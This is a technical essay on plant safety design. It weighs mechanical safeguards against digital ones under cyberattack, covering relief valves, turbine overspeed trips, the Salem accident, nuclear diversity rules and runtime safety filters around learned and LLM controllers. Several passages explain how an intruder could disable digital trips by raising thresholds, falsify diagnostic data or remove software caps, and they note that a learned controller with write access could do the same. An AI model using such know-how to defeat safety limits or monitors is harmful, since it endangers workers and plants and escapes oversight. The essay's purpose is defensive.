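A relief valve is different because its failure probability multiplies every term in these equations, including the terms for attacks. A valve with a PFDavg of 0.01 therefore makes a burst from an attack a hundred times less likely, whatever the probability of the attack. This is a strong advantage because attack probabilities are so hard to estimate.

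The figure of 0.01 is an average. An intruder who could read the maintenance schedule might wait until just before a proof test, when the valve is about twice as likely as average to have stuck. Someone who attacked 100 identical plants at once would have a 63% chance of finding at least one valve that failed to open.

### Security PHA Review

Marszal and McGlone turned the argument into a procedure. It builds on process hazard analysis (PHA), in which a team goes through a plant section by section, asks what would happen if, say, flow stopped or pressure rose, and lists the causes, consequences and safeguards. A Security PHA Review takes the finished study and asks up to three further questions about each scenario:

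1. Could someone who controls the plant's computers set off the scenario? If not, the team moves on.
2. Could that person also defeat every safeguard? If even one is out of reach, the team moves on.
3. If the whole scenario is "hackable", how bad is the outcome? The team either assigns a security level to match or recommends a safeguard that nobody can hack.

The ISA/IEC 62443 standards define security levels from 1, for casual or accidental intrusion, to 4, for skilled and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. Each level is a set of qualitative requirements, so engineers cannot multiply it by a PFDavg. A group of control equipment must meet the highest level that any of its scenarios requires, so one dangerous scenario can raise the cost of securing the whole group.

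Marszal gives the example of a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting it with hydrogen. The reaction gives off heat, and cool hydrogen injected between the catalyst beds keeps the temperature down. If an intruder shuts off the cool hydrogen, the heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, until the vessel or its piping fails. The safeguards are two alarms and a programmable shutdown, all hackable. If the resulting fire might kill one person, the example company's criteria call for level 2, which the plant can reasonably achieve. If the release might instead form a toxic cloud that kills several people off site, the criteria call for level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes.

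No relief valve can stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal therefore adds an analog copy of the shutdown. A second temperature sensor feeds an analog transmitter, which sends a current to a relay. When the current indicates too high a temperature, the relay cuts the power that maintains the shutoff valve's air supply, and the valve closes. An intruder who freezes the SIS output in the "on" position cannot prevent this.

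The analog copy shares its shutoff valve with the SIS, so a stuck valve disables both. Tantawy and colleagues note that sensors and valves are often the weakest parts of a safety function and that the logic solver is seldom the problem. The copy therefore protects well against an intruder but much less against ordinary breakdowns, and a company should not multiply the two PFDavg figures as if the functions were independent.

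Shell has explored a similar approach. In ISAGCA's *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis* (2020), Duck and the industry analyst Larry O'Brien advise companies to look for scenarios with severe consequences, such as a possible death, in which every barrier is vulnerable to cyberattack. Companies should then try to add at least one barrier that is not vulnerable, such as a relief valve or a non-programmable shutdown. Where that is impossible, they should assume that an attack is more likely to succeed and plan strong countermeasures. Duck and O'Brien also observe that maintenance departments often give security controls lower priority than valves and instruments, which is a practical reason to prefer a safeguard the maintenance crew already takes seriously.

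The review takes little work because it reuses an existing study, but it therefore omits any scenario that the first team discarded as too unlikely. Its second question is also rather coarse. A single unhackable safeguard removes a scenario from consideration, even if that safeguard fails one time in a hundred and the company had counted on all its layers together to fail only one time in 100,000. Wright and colleagues are more cautious than Marszal here and recommend combining physical safeguards with digital ones.

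### Four remedies for a pump station

In his slides, Marszal applies the review to an oil pipeline where a booster pump moves oil from a surge tank into the outgoing line. An intruder overrides the high-pressure shutdown and the pressure and flow alarms, then closes a valve downstream. The pump keeps running against the closed valve until the pipe ruptures and the oil catches fire. Every safeguard is hackable, and Marszal suggests that security level 3 might be suitable. He also offers four physical remedies, some of which fit the label "non-hackable" better than others.

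Stronger pipe is the most convincing option. If the pipe can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce, no device has to act, but engineers must calculate that pressure for the worst conditions software can create. The pressure from a centrifugal pump rises with the square of its speed, so an intruder who could run the motor 10% faster would raise the pressure by 21%. Slamming a valve shut on moving oil also sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, and the pipe's pressure rating must cover that wave too.

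*Pressure relief or spillback* opens a path from the high-pressure side to the pump's inlet or another safe place. It works against any sequence of commands, as long as the path is large enough and has no motorised valve that an intruder could close.

The *motor overload relay* is the weakest of the four. It disconnects the pump when the motor draws an abnormal current. In the traditional design, excess current heats a two-metal strip, which bends and opens a contact. Software cannot change how the strip bends. But when the outlet of a typical centrifugal pump closes, the flow stops and the motor draws less current, so a relay of this design would not trip. Marszal's description does include insufficient current, but detecting that usually takes an electronic relay. Many of these now contain a microprocessor, and some accept new settings over the plant network.

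An overload relay that contains a microprocessor fails Marszal's own rule that "Microprocessors are hackable". McGlone nevertheless listed overload relays with relief valves as non-hackable in an interview with ISA, the professional society that published their book. His description of the typical redesign as "a device with a spring or gear instead of a microprocessor" is more defensible, because it identifies the mechanism rather than the product category. A relay with fixed code, manual dials and no network port falls between hackable and non-hackable, because a compromised supplier could still have altered the code before delivery.

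An analog copy of the shutdown needs the same scrutiny. Its transmitter and current relay must both be truly analog, and many modern replacements are not. Years later, a technician who replaces a broken part with the current model could unknowingly make the safeguard hackable. Wright and colleagues point out that most hazard analysis methods focus on the design stage and give little guidance for operation and maintenance, when such a swap would happen.

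### Diversity in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with a related problem that involves no attacker. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, so that one broken part cannot disable it. But if all the channels run identical software, one hidden defect can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. In 1969, its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. The NRC's current guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), explains that most digital systems are too complex to test fully, and that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. The NRC therefore asks what would happen if one occurred, much as CCE does with attacks.

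The usual answer is diversity, which means performing a protective function in a second way that the same defect is unlikely to affect. The NRC's design criteria require two independent systems of different design for controlling the nuclear reaction, one of which must use control rods. For digital protection, a 1993 NRC policy also called for separate displays and manual controls in the main control room.

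The current policy, which the commission approved in 2023, is more flexible. An applicant must show that each common-cause failure is preventable, that the plant can limit its effects, or that the failure contributes little to risk. If the failure is significant and the applicant cannot justify other measures, the plant must have a diverse means of protection, which can be automatic or manual and need not meet the full standard for safety equipment. The policy still requires independent control room displays and controls, but they do not have to be hardwired, and an applicant may propose another approach that is equally safe.

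NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (December 2025) proposed writing a newer engineering standard into the commission's regulations. Designers would have to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function, but could use methods other than diversity. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that regulators elsewhere all recognise the need for diversity but accept different ways of showing that a plant has dealt with common-cause failures. Data on digital failures is still being assembled, and in NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), Idaho researchers recommend adding it to the commission's reliability databases.

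The nuclear rules support the claim that copies of the same software do not count as independent layers, but not a general ban on software in the last line, since a second digital system with a different design can qualify as diverse. Using different designs is a reasonable defense against accidental defects, because two separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. It is weaker against an intruder, who can exploit a different flaw in each system or log in to both with one stolen password.

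## The case for digital trips over mechanical ones

The Idaho method counts the mechanical overspeed trip, which contains no software, among its strongest protections. Yet turbine owners have spent decades removing these trips, and by 2006 the largest manufacturers had stopped fitting them to new turbines, with the approval of major insurers. Mechanical trips fell out of favor because they can drift or stick without anyone noticing, and the usual way to test one is to run the turbine at overspeed.

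### Two ways to stop a turbine

A turbine that drives a generator normally turns at a speed set by the electricity grid, which is 1,800 revolutions per minute (rpm) at many American nuclear plants. If the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid, the steam keeps pushing the turbine without the generator's load to resist it, and the shaft can reach a dangerous speed within seconds. The force pulling on the blades grows with the square of the speed, so it is 21% higher at 110% of normal speed and about 2.6 times as high at 160%. Blades that break off can fly through the casing. EPRI's *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006), a guide from the US power industry's research institute, puts the loss from one destroyed large turbine at well over $100 million.

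The ordinary control valves should throttle the steam before that happens. If they don't, the overspeed trip closes a separate set of stop valves, typically at about 110% of normal speed. Oil pressure holds these valves open against springs, so the trip only has to release the oil to close them.

In the mechanical design, a small off-centre weight sits inside the end of the shaft, and a spring holds it in. As the shaft speeds up, the outward pull on the weight grows until it overcomes the spring. The weight then moves out and strikes a trigger, which opens a valve that drains the oil. Springs on the stop valves and the flow of steam then push those valves shut.

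The electronic design uses a toothed iron wheel on the shaft. Each tooth produces a pulse as it passes a magnetic probe, so a wheel with 60 teeth gives 1,800 pulses a second at 1,800 rpm. A circuit converts the pulses into a speed and compares it with a threshold. If the speed is above the threshold, the circuit cuts the current to solenoid valves (small valves moved by an electromagnet), which open and release the oil. A power failure also opens the valves.

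Modern electronic trips have three such channels, and the turbine stops when any two of them signal an overspeed. To see why, suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real overspeed and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an overspeed | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
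| Two channels, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only arrangement in the table that performs well on both measures. It also lets technicians test one channel while the other two protect the turbine. But the 0.0003 figure assumes that the channels fail independently. If one failure in twenty affected all three channels together, such as through a shared software defect, the chance of missing an overspeed would rise to about 0.0008, and shared causes would account for most of it. EPRI acknowledges that good engineering can reduce common-cause software failures but cannot eliminate them.

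### EPRI's argument in 2006

The first complaint in EPRI's guide is that mechanical trips are imprecise. Friction, dirt and changes in the spring can move the trip point by up to 50 rpm in either direction. A trip set for 1,980 rpm on an 1,800 rpm turbine might therefore act anywhere from 1,930 to 2,030 rpm, or between 107% and 113% of normal speed. A 5% change in the resisting force is enough to move the trip point by 50 rpm, because the pull on the weight grows with the square of the speed. This drift alone is seldom disastrous. Many manufacturers design rotors to withstand 120% of their maximum continuous speed, according to *Pushing machines to the limit*, a Control Engineering article by two managers at the turbine maker GE. But a turbine keeps accelerating briefly after a trip, so a late trip uses up some of that margin.

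The mechanical trip's lack of self-diagnosis is more serious. A stuck weight gives no sign of trouble, whereas an electronic trip can continuously compare its three speed readings and raise an alarm when one differs from the others. The mechanical trip therefore depends on proof tests, as a relief valve does.

EPRI's strongest argument for digital trips was that mechanical ones are dangerous to test. Most plants set the electronic trip to act at a lower speed than the mechanical one, so they had to disable the electronic trip to test the mechanical one. They then ran the turbine above its normal speed, with only the mechanical trip and an operator at a manual switch to stop it. EPRI reports an insurers' estimate that half of all catastrophic overspeed events at power plants happened during such tests.

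That estimate comes from a 1999 article in *Orbit*, the magazine of Bently Nevada, a company that sells electronic monitoring equipment. The exact share therefore deserves some caution, although *Steam Turbine Overspeed Protection Systems*, from the insurer AEGIS, also reports that a number of overspeed incidents have happened during testing. Even if the share is right, it is evidence against deliberately creating a demand on the trip with the backup switched off, as the plant did in these tests. It does not show that mechanical trips fail more often than electronic ones.

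Technicians can test an electronic trip without overspeeding the turbine. They can feed a false speed signal into one channel at a time, or temporarily lower the threshold and trip the turbine at or below its normal speed. GE's *Overspeed test upgrade* offers an automated test for turbines without mechanical trips. The test runs at part speed while the turbine is shutting down.

But testing with a false signal checks only the electronics. In McGroarty's *Mechanical or electrical trip system testing?* (2012), the insurance executive Edward Clark prefers electronic trips but warns that the usual electronic test does not check the steam valve. He recommends moving the valves at least weekly to keep deposits from jamming them. Ron Reeves, who runs a turbine service company, still wants a test in which the whole system stops a turbine that is running too fast.

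EPRI also considered the valves the weakest part. It cites a survey of 552 emergency shutdown valves that found 127 critical failures, including 46 valves that did not move and 75 that leaked. Replacing the weight with a computer helps the valves only by letting a plant test the trip more often without overspeeding the turbine.

### What failed at Salem

In November 1991, an overspeed destroyed the turbine at Salem Unit 2, a nuclear plant in New Jersey. EPRI lists the accident among the failures of mechanical trips. The NRC's detailed investigation, Ornstein's *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (1995), gives a different account.

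Staff were running a monthly test of the turbine's mechanical protective devices while the plant was at full power. To keep the test from stopping the turbine, an operator held down a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip and 12 other trip signals. That left three electrically operated solenoid valves to protect the turbine from overspeed.

The mechanical devices had just passed their test when the oil pressure dropped for a second and a half. The drop set off a reactor shutdown, and the turbine's steam valves began to close. The first solenoid valve should have kept them closed, but it was stuck, so the stop valves reopened when the oil pressure recovered. The generator disconnected from the grid 30 seconds after the shutdown signal, as designed, and the unloaded turbine began to accelerate. At about 103% of normal speed, the electronic controller signalled the other two solenoid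 valves to open, but they were stuck too, and the operator was still holding the lever.

The turbine reached about 2,900 rpm, 60% above its normal speed. Debris tore through a steel casing more than an inch thick, and some landed over 100 yards away. Hydrogen from the generator exploded and oil caught fire. Nobody was seriously hurt and no radioactive material escaped, but the plant was shut for six months, with repairs estimated at $100 million to $600 million.

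Salem is poor evidence against the spring-loaded weight, which had worked when staff tested it but was out of action when the turbine oversped. It is also poor evidence against electronic speed sensing, since the controller sent the right signal but sludge from degraded hydraulic fluid had jammed the valves that should have responded.

Staff had missed a clear warning three weeks earlier, when two of the solenoid valves failed a test during start-up. Operators and supervisors did not believe both could fail at once, so they suspected the test procedure and let the turbine start. The plant's owner, PSE&G, later agreed that this had contributed to the accident. The usual test could not reveal a single stuck valve, because it operated both valves together and passed if either one worked. After the accident, the Waterford plant in Louisiana tested its own valves of the same model separately for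 the first time and found that the first one it tried was stuck.

The manufacturer had estimated that each turbine had between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that threw out debris. After the Salem accident, Ornstein used operating experience to calculate a chance of about one in a thousand. Ornstein's estimate is rough because it is based on one accident, but the manufacturer's analysis had left out dirty oil, poor tests and operator error, any of which can disable several safeguards at once.

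Better diagnostics do not help if staff do not believe them. In May 1992, an automatic tester at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas reported six faults in the turbine's protection. Staff blamed the tester and did the tests by hand. Two weeks later it reported the same six faults, and staff again blamed it and tested by hand. During an unrelated shutdown in June, they found two loose wires in the turbine's control cabinet. One had disabled one of the redundant circuits that trip the turbine when the reactor shuts down.

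### What the industry asks for now

The main standard for these systems is the American Petroleum Institute's API 670. It dates from 1976 (Sabin, 2001, *A New Edition of API 670*), and the sixth and current edition, *Machinery Protection Systems*, came out in July 2025. According to Operations Engineer's *Preventing overspeeds*, the standard describes only electronic overspeed detection, with three dedicated circuits and two-out-of-three voting. The 2003 edition of API 612, a companion standard for steam turbines, required at least two separate solenoid valves.

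Sources disagree on how binding this is. The GE managers in Control Engineering write that the institute's member companies must comply and that the emergency trip must be electronic. Emerson's *Rotating Machinery Protection and API Standard 670* (2015), a supplier's article since updated for the sixth edition, calls API 670 a purchasing specification that users can choose whether to apply. Emerson's description fits better with the insurers' rules, which still allow mechanical trips.

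In *Steam Turbines* (2013, last revised January 2024), the industrial insurer FM Global recommends an electronic trip for turbines that drive generators. For turbines that drive pumps, compressors and other machinery, it accepts a mechanical or an electronic trip. It wants speed sensors that no other system shares, and three circuits that trip the turbine whenever two of them either detect an overspeed or fail. Another insurer, AXA XL, wants at least two independent overspeed devices on every turbine. The backup can be mechanical or electronic but must respond only to rotor speed. A plant can therefore keep its mechanical trip and satisfy both insurers, as long as any turbine that drives a generator also has an electronic one.

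Electronic trips can have high safety ratings. Emerson's *AMS 6300 SIS* (2024), for example, is certified for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, but that rating does not cover the steam valves. If the trip depends on a single stop valve with an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.01, the complete function reaches only SIL 1, however good the electronics are.

It is hard to say how often modern electronic trips fail in service. *Keeping Turbines Safe* (2015), an article in FM Global's magazine, reports that the insurer's clients had 17 steam turbine losses from overspeed between 1989 and 2008, costing nearly $60 million. The article does not give the type of trip on each turbine or the number of turbines that ran safely. AEGIS thinks that better technology and training have made overspeed events rarer, but that complacency about operation and maintenance can cancel out the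 benefit.

In several known accidents, the steam valves failed. In 2007, a turbine at the Dallman power station in Illinois broke apart after its trip and governor valves did not close fully, according to an incident summary from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution. Falling masonry hit a workshop where 14 people worked on weekdays, but the accident happened on a Saturday evening. Repairs took about 17 months.

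### Digital protection beyond turbines

Pressure protection has moved in the same direction. A high-integrity pressure protection system (HIPPS) is a safety instrumented system that measures the pressure in a pipeline or vessel and closes fast valves upstream before the pressure gets too high. Because a HIPPS stops more gas from coming in instead of letting it out through a relief valve, it avoids releasing or burning the gas. It can also allow a company to install much smaller relief valves and flares than the full flow would require.

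That saving leaves the plant more exposed to attack. Suppose a pipeline can deliver 100 tonnes of gas an hour to a vessel and the relief valve can release only 20, because the designers counted on the HIPPS to stop the rest. If an intruder disables the HIPPS and holds the inlet open, the pressure will keep rising even though the relief valve opens as it should. The vessel depends on software when a HIPPS replaces relief capacity instead of adding a layer of protection to a full-sized relief valve.

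Companies now also want more data from these systems. Zafar (2026), in *Safety and Edge Computing*, proposes connecting a separate computer to watch for drifting sensors and slow valves. The computer would receive a copy of each sensor signal through an isolator and share no hardware with the safety logic. It could not change settings or send commands, and Zafar recommends one-way links between the networks. The design is sensible, but the one-way hardware is essential because some of the network protocols he lists normally carry traffic in both directions. Ordinary software labeled "read-only" would give much weaker protection.

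A one-way link also leaves an indirect route for an attack. Zafar suggests that good diagnostic data could justify longer intervals between tests, if new reliability calculations support them. An intruder who falsified the data could persuade engineers to test a failing valve less often, without touching the safety system. Plants can guard against this by checking the data against a physical test before they change the schedule.

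Like many pressure transmitters and motor overload relays, turbine trips have taken on more digital functions. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that cheaper processing power lets them monitor several turbine measurements at once and time the whole shutdown system. In September 2026, Emerson updated its turbine protection system with continuous data streaming, simpler connections, and changes that it says improve cybersecurity (Emerson, 2026).

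### The defenders' answer to an intruder

EPRI's comparison lists drawbacks of electronic trips such as complexity, unfamiliar procedures and parts that quickly become obsolete, but it does not count deliberate attack. The guide does mention attack in its design advice. It says that a trip should protect itself from changes by any connected remote system, and that its local display should guard against malicious changes to the threshold "to the level desired by the plant owner".

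This omission matters because the threshold in an electronic trip is a stored number. If an intruder raises it too high in all three channels, none of them will trip at a dangerous speed, and the voting offers no protection. Self-diagnosis may not help either, since every part is working properly. To destroy the turbine, the intruder would still have to disconnect the generator and keep the steam flowing, but many plants also control both by computer. A learned controller with write access to the same settings could make the same changes. To change the threshold on a mechanical trip, someone has to go to the turbine and adjust the spring.

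Defenders of digital trips have three good replies: separate the trip from the control system, lock its settings and keep its logic simple.

Separation has become much stronger since EPRI wrote. Popplewell, Kamphaus and colleagues (2016), in *Safety system separation*, explain that the fifth edition of API 670, from 2014, requires the trip to be physically separate from the turbine's controller so that faults or changes in the controller can't block the trip. This would also prevent an intruder who can reach only the controller from blocking it. But separate boxes may still be connected to the same network. Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* advertises "full DCS integration", meaning a connection to the plant's distributed control system. This connection is harmless if it can only send data out, so a buyer needs to know whether it can also carry data in.

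Locked settings help against accidents as well as attacks. EPRI considered human error the most likely cause of catastrophe if users can change the threshold, because a technician who restores the wrong value after a test silently disables the protection. It recommended strict controls, and a key switch or similar physical control for the test mode. A key works only if staff turn it back and the circuit physically blocks changes. If the program only reads the key's position as an input, altered software could ignore it. Intruders have tried to rewrite protective software, as in the 2017 Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers.

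Simplicity may be the best of the three arguments. The trip only has to compare one speed with one threshold, which is far easier to check than the software of a whole plant. But the market is moving towards devices that also stream data, test themselves and monitor several other measurements, and these are less simple.

Most of the benefits EPRI described do not require a network. A plant could use three fixed-logic modules with their own probes, set the thresholds with switches inside a locked cabinet, and wire the outputs directly to the solenoid valves. Technicians could test each module with a portable signal generator. For alarms, EPRI suggests simple relay contacts, which can light a warning in the control room without giving anyone there access to the settings. An intruder on the network could not reach such a trip. A compromised supplier would still be a risk, as with fixed-code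 relays, but compromising a supplier would be much harder than changing a threshold remotely.

### Keeping both trips

A plant could also keep the mechanical trip as a backup to the electronic one. Suppose, for illustration, that the electronic sensing and voting fail on 0.0008 of demands, as in the earlier example with shared causes. Suppose also that the mechanical weight and its trigger fail on 0.02 of demands, and the steam valves that both trips use fail on 0.01.

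| Trips on the turbine | Chance of failure, random faults only | Chance of failure if an intruder has disabled the electronic trip |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic only | 0.011 | 1 |
| Mechanical only | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.010 | 0.030 |

Random faults alone give little reason to keep the mechanical trip, which lowers the chance of failure only from 0.011 to 0.010. It also needs maintenance and risky tests, and EPRI warns that owners cannot leave it in place unused, because a weight that moves out by accident can unbalance the rotor. EPRI's conclusion was reasonable for random faults, but the mechanical trip also saves the turbine in 97 out of 100 attempted attacks.

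Whether the mechanical trip is worth the risk of testing it depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that the weight fails to act in one annual test in 50, and that operators, who add steam slowly and stand ready to stop it, lose control in one of every 100 such failures. One test in 5,000 would then destroy the turbine. Keeping the mechanical trip would save more turbines than it destroyed if each turbine faced a capable attack more often than about once in 5,000 years. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, and the test figures are guesses.

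Plants can make the tests safer, however. Ornstein found that the design at Hope Creek, next door to Salem, kept the electrical overspeed trip active during tests of the mechanical one, and vice versa. For the test, a plant could set the electronic trip slightly above the mechanical one, so that the electronic trip would stop the turbine if the mechanical trip's weight stuck. The turbine would still run above its normal speed, with extra stress on the rotor, but its protection would no longer depend on one device and an operator's reactions. With that change, keeping both trips looks like the better choice for a large turbine whose electronic trip is connected to a network. The mechanical trip adds much less if the electronic one is isolated and has fixed logic.

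A second trip does not protect a turbine if the steam cannot be shut off. *Report following the investigation of a turbine breakdown with subsequent fire* (2021), from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, PSA, describes such a case at the Tjeldbergodden methanol plant. In December 2020, operators tried to shut down a turbine that had both electronic speed monitoring and a mechanical trip. The generator disconnected from the grid as intended, but a valve that should have stopped steam from flowing back into the turbine from the plant's medium-pressure network did not close.

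Enough steam got through to accelerate the shaft from 5,000 to 5,250 rpm in three and a half seconds. Blades came loose, the shaft broke, and flying parts cut an oil pipe and started a fire. Some went through the building's walls. Nobody was hurt, but methanol production stopped for about 12 weeks. Both trips relied on that valve to keep the steam out. Staff had made temporary repairs to it in the weeks before the accident, and the plant's maintenance system rated its importance for safety as "low".

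## The case for software limits around AI controllers

A relief valve or an overspeed trip responds to one quantity at one threshold. Advocates of software limits consider this a weakness because the danger in a plant usually depends on several readings together. Suppose the inlet valve on the pressure vessel takes four seconds to close, and the pressure can rise by up to 0.1 bar a second. A fixed trip must act at least 0.4 bar below the highest pressure the owner will accept, even when the pressure is hardly moving. If the pressure is rising by only 0.01 bar a second, software that also measures the rate of rise could let it come within 0.04 bar of that limit. The software could also start to throttle the inlet as soon as a downstream valve closes, before the pressure rises. The plant could run closer to its limits, and the software would still correct problems earlier, usually without a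 shutdown.

In runtime assurance, software checks each command from the learned controller and overrides the unsafe ones. This appeals to control researchers because they can prove little about learned controllers themselves. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns without a model of the plant. Process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, during and after training, but Bloor and colleagues note that the standard methods mostly satisfy limits on average and only once training is over. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

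A guard avoids this problem because its proof does not involve the neural network. For example, *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) derives a cap on a power inverter's output current. The cap holds for any main controller whose output does not jump as the inverter's state changes.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

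The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, has three parts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes them as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two has control.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes a plant with three water tanks, each with a cross-section of 0.015 square metres and a safe level between 0.12 and 0.30 metres. Suppose a learned controller sets the inflow to one of these tanks through a valve that passes at most 0.15 litres a second and takes four seconds to close. If the outlet is blocked, full inflow raises the level by 10 millimetres a second.

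1. Twice a second, the monitor reads the level.
2. It calculates how high the water could get if the valve stayed fully open until the next reading and the safe controller then closed it. The level would rise 5 millimetres in the half-second and another 20 while the valve closed.
3. If the result is no higher than 0.30 metres, the learned controller's command goes through. Once the level is above 0.275 metres, the safe controller takes over and closes the valve.
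4. When the level has fallen to, say, 0.25 metres, the monitor gives control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes this return part of the monitor's job. The gap between the two levels stops the controllers from alternating rapidly.

Engineers can prove that the water never passes 0.30 metres, whatever the neural network commands, because the proof covers only the monitor, the valve and the safe controller.

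The drawback is that the learned controller can operate only in the region of states from which the safe controller is proven to recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this region for mobile robots by switching between several safe controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults. For a chemical reactor, finding even one safe controller with a large proven region can be hard.

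### A barrier that tightens near the limit

A control barrier function leaves the learned controller in charge but restricts it more as the limit approaches. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, give the standard condition, which in its simplest form is:

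dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. At worst it decays exponentially, so it never reaches zero.

For the tank, h is 0.30 − L, where L is the water level in metres. The level changes at a rate of (inflow − outflow) ÷ A, where A is the tank's cross-section. Substituting this into the condition gives a cap on the inflow:

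inflow ≤ outflow + α × A × (0.30 − L)

Suppose α is 0.1 per second, the outflow is 0.05 litres a second, and the learned controller keeps requesting the full 0.15.

| Water level | Highest inflow the barrier allows | Inflow the valve delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.20 litres/s | 0.15 litres/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.125 litres/s | 0.125 litres/s |
| 0.28 m | 0.08 litres/s | 0.08 litres/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.05 litres/s | 0.05 litres/s |

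The filter does not restrict the learned controller below about 0.23 metres. At the limit, the controller can still replace the water that leaves, so production continues. A smaller α would make the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

The proof requires that some available command always satisfies the inequality. Closing the valve is enough for this tank's upper limit, although a slow valve needs extra margin in case the outlet suddenly blocks. The lower limit of 0.12 metres is less secure. If users draw 0.2 litres a second and the valve can supply only 0.15, no command that a filter could choose will hold the level.

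### Correcting or replacing a command

A plant with many valves and limits needs more than a single cap. In each cycle, the software can solve a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the AI requested:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to every safety constraint

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out this calculation for laboratories run by AI, with barrier functions as the constraints. The tank has only one valve, so the answer is the lower of the requested inflow and the cap.

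A predictive safety filter looks further ahead, using a model to search for a series of future commands that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state where the plant can remain safe. If such a series can start with the AI's command, the filter passes that command unchanged. Without the condition on the final state, the filter cannot guarantee that a safe command will still exist at the next step. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), which applies a filter to a learned controller for a simulated nuclear reactor, omits this condition, so its filter lacks that guarantee.

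When the choices are discrete, such as whether to disconnect a power line, a shield can simulate the proposed action and substitute another if the result would break a limit. Shields can in theory prevent every violation, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that they often need a model of the plant, a predefined set of safe states or an outside supervisor.

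### When the assumptions fail

All three mechanisms assume an accurate model, honest sensors and a computer that nobody has tampered with. Some failures do much more harm than others. In the tank with the barrier filter, and a learned controller that always requests full inflow, the effects would be:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the water |
|---|---|
| The true outflow is 0.03 litres/s, but the model assumes 0.05 | It settles at 0.313 m, just over 1 cm too high |
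| The level sensor reads 2 cm low | It settles at 0.32 m |
| The level reading freezes at 0.20 m | It passes 0.30 m after 15 seconds and keeps rising |
| An intruder removes the cap from the software | It keeps rising |

Engineers can deal with the first two by setting the software limit a few centimetres lower. The measured level still rises with the true level, so the filter keeps tightening and a small error causes only a small overshoot. A larger margin would not help with a frozen reading or altered software, because the filter would no longer respond to the water level.

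### Results on real and simulated plants

One of the best hardware tests comes from Bosch, although the main controller was not a learned one. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) ran a barrier filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the filter never took longer than about 28 microseconds. Computing time should therefore be no obstacle for a similarly simple filter on a chemical plant, where a control cycle may last seconds. However, the paper's proof applies to linear systems, and many chemical processes are strongly nonlinear.

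Tests of learned controllers on real equipment have mostly taken place in buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live trials at two commercial sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this controller could guarantee limits on its own actions, such as setpoints, but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within their limits. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in an occupied house, where a fixed software rule blocked any setpoint below 17°C. Such a rule needs no model and is hard to get wrong, but it limits the setpoint, not the temperature, so the house could still get cold if the heater broke.

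Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese tested their filter in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus power grid. The filter adjusts the power from inverters to keep the frequency there within 0.07 hertz of the normal 60. When the researchers suddenly added 525 megawatts of load, the frequency at several inverters fell below this band without the filter but stayed within it with the filter. The main controllers in this test were also conventional.

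The same study measured two ways the protection can fail. When some inverters reached their power limits, the frequency at one of them dropped below the band despite the filter. The filter also failed when it reacted too slowly. There were no violations with a time constant of up to about 0.012 seconds, but they appeared and grew beyond that. They began earlier in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design, so relying on the simplified model alone would have been too optimistic. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) also lists as an open question how to keep the grid stable when many such filters interact with different devices.

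The most informative experiment for a process plant uses a simulated distillation column in which a large language model (LLM) chooses purity targets every five minutes. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put a gate between the LLM and the ordinary controllers. For each proposed target, the gate copies the column's state, simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine limits. If the simulated column breaks any of them, the gate keeps the last target it accepted. At one operating point, the accumulated control error in the worst run fell from 11.46 without the gate to 0.774 with it.

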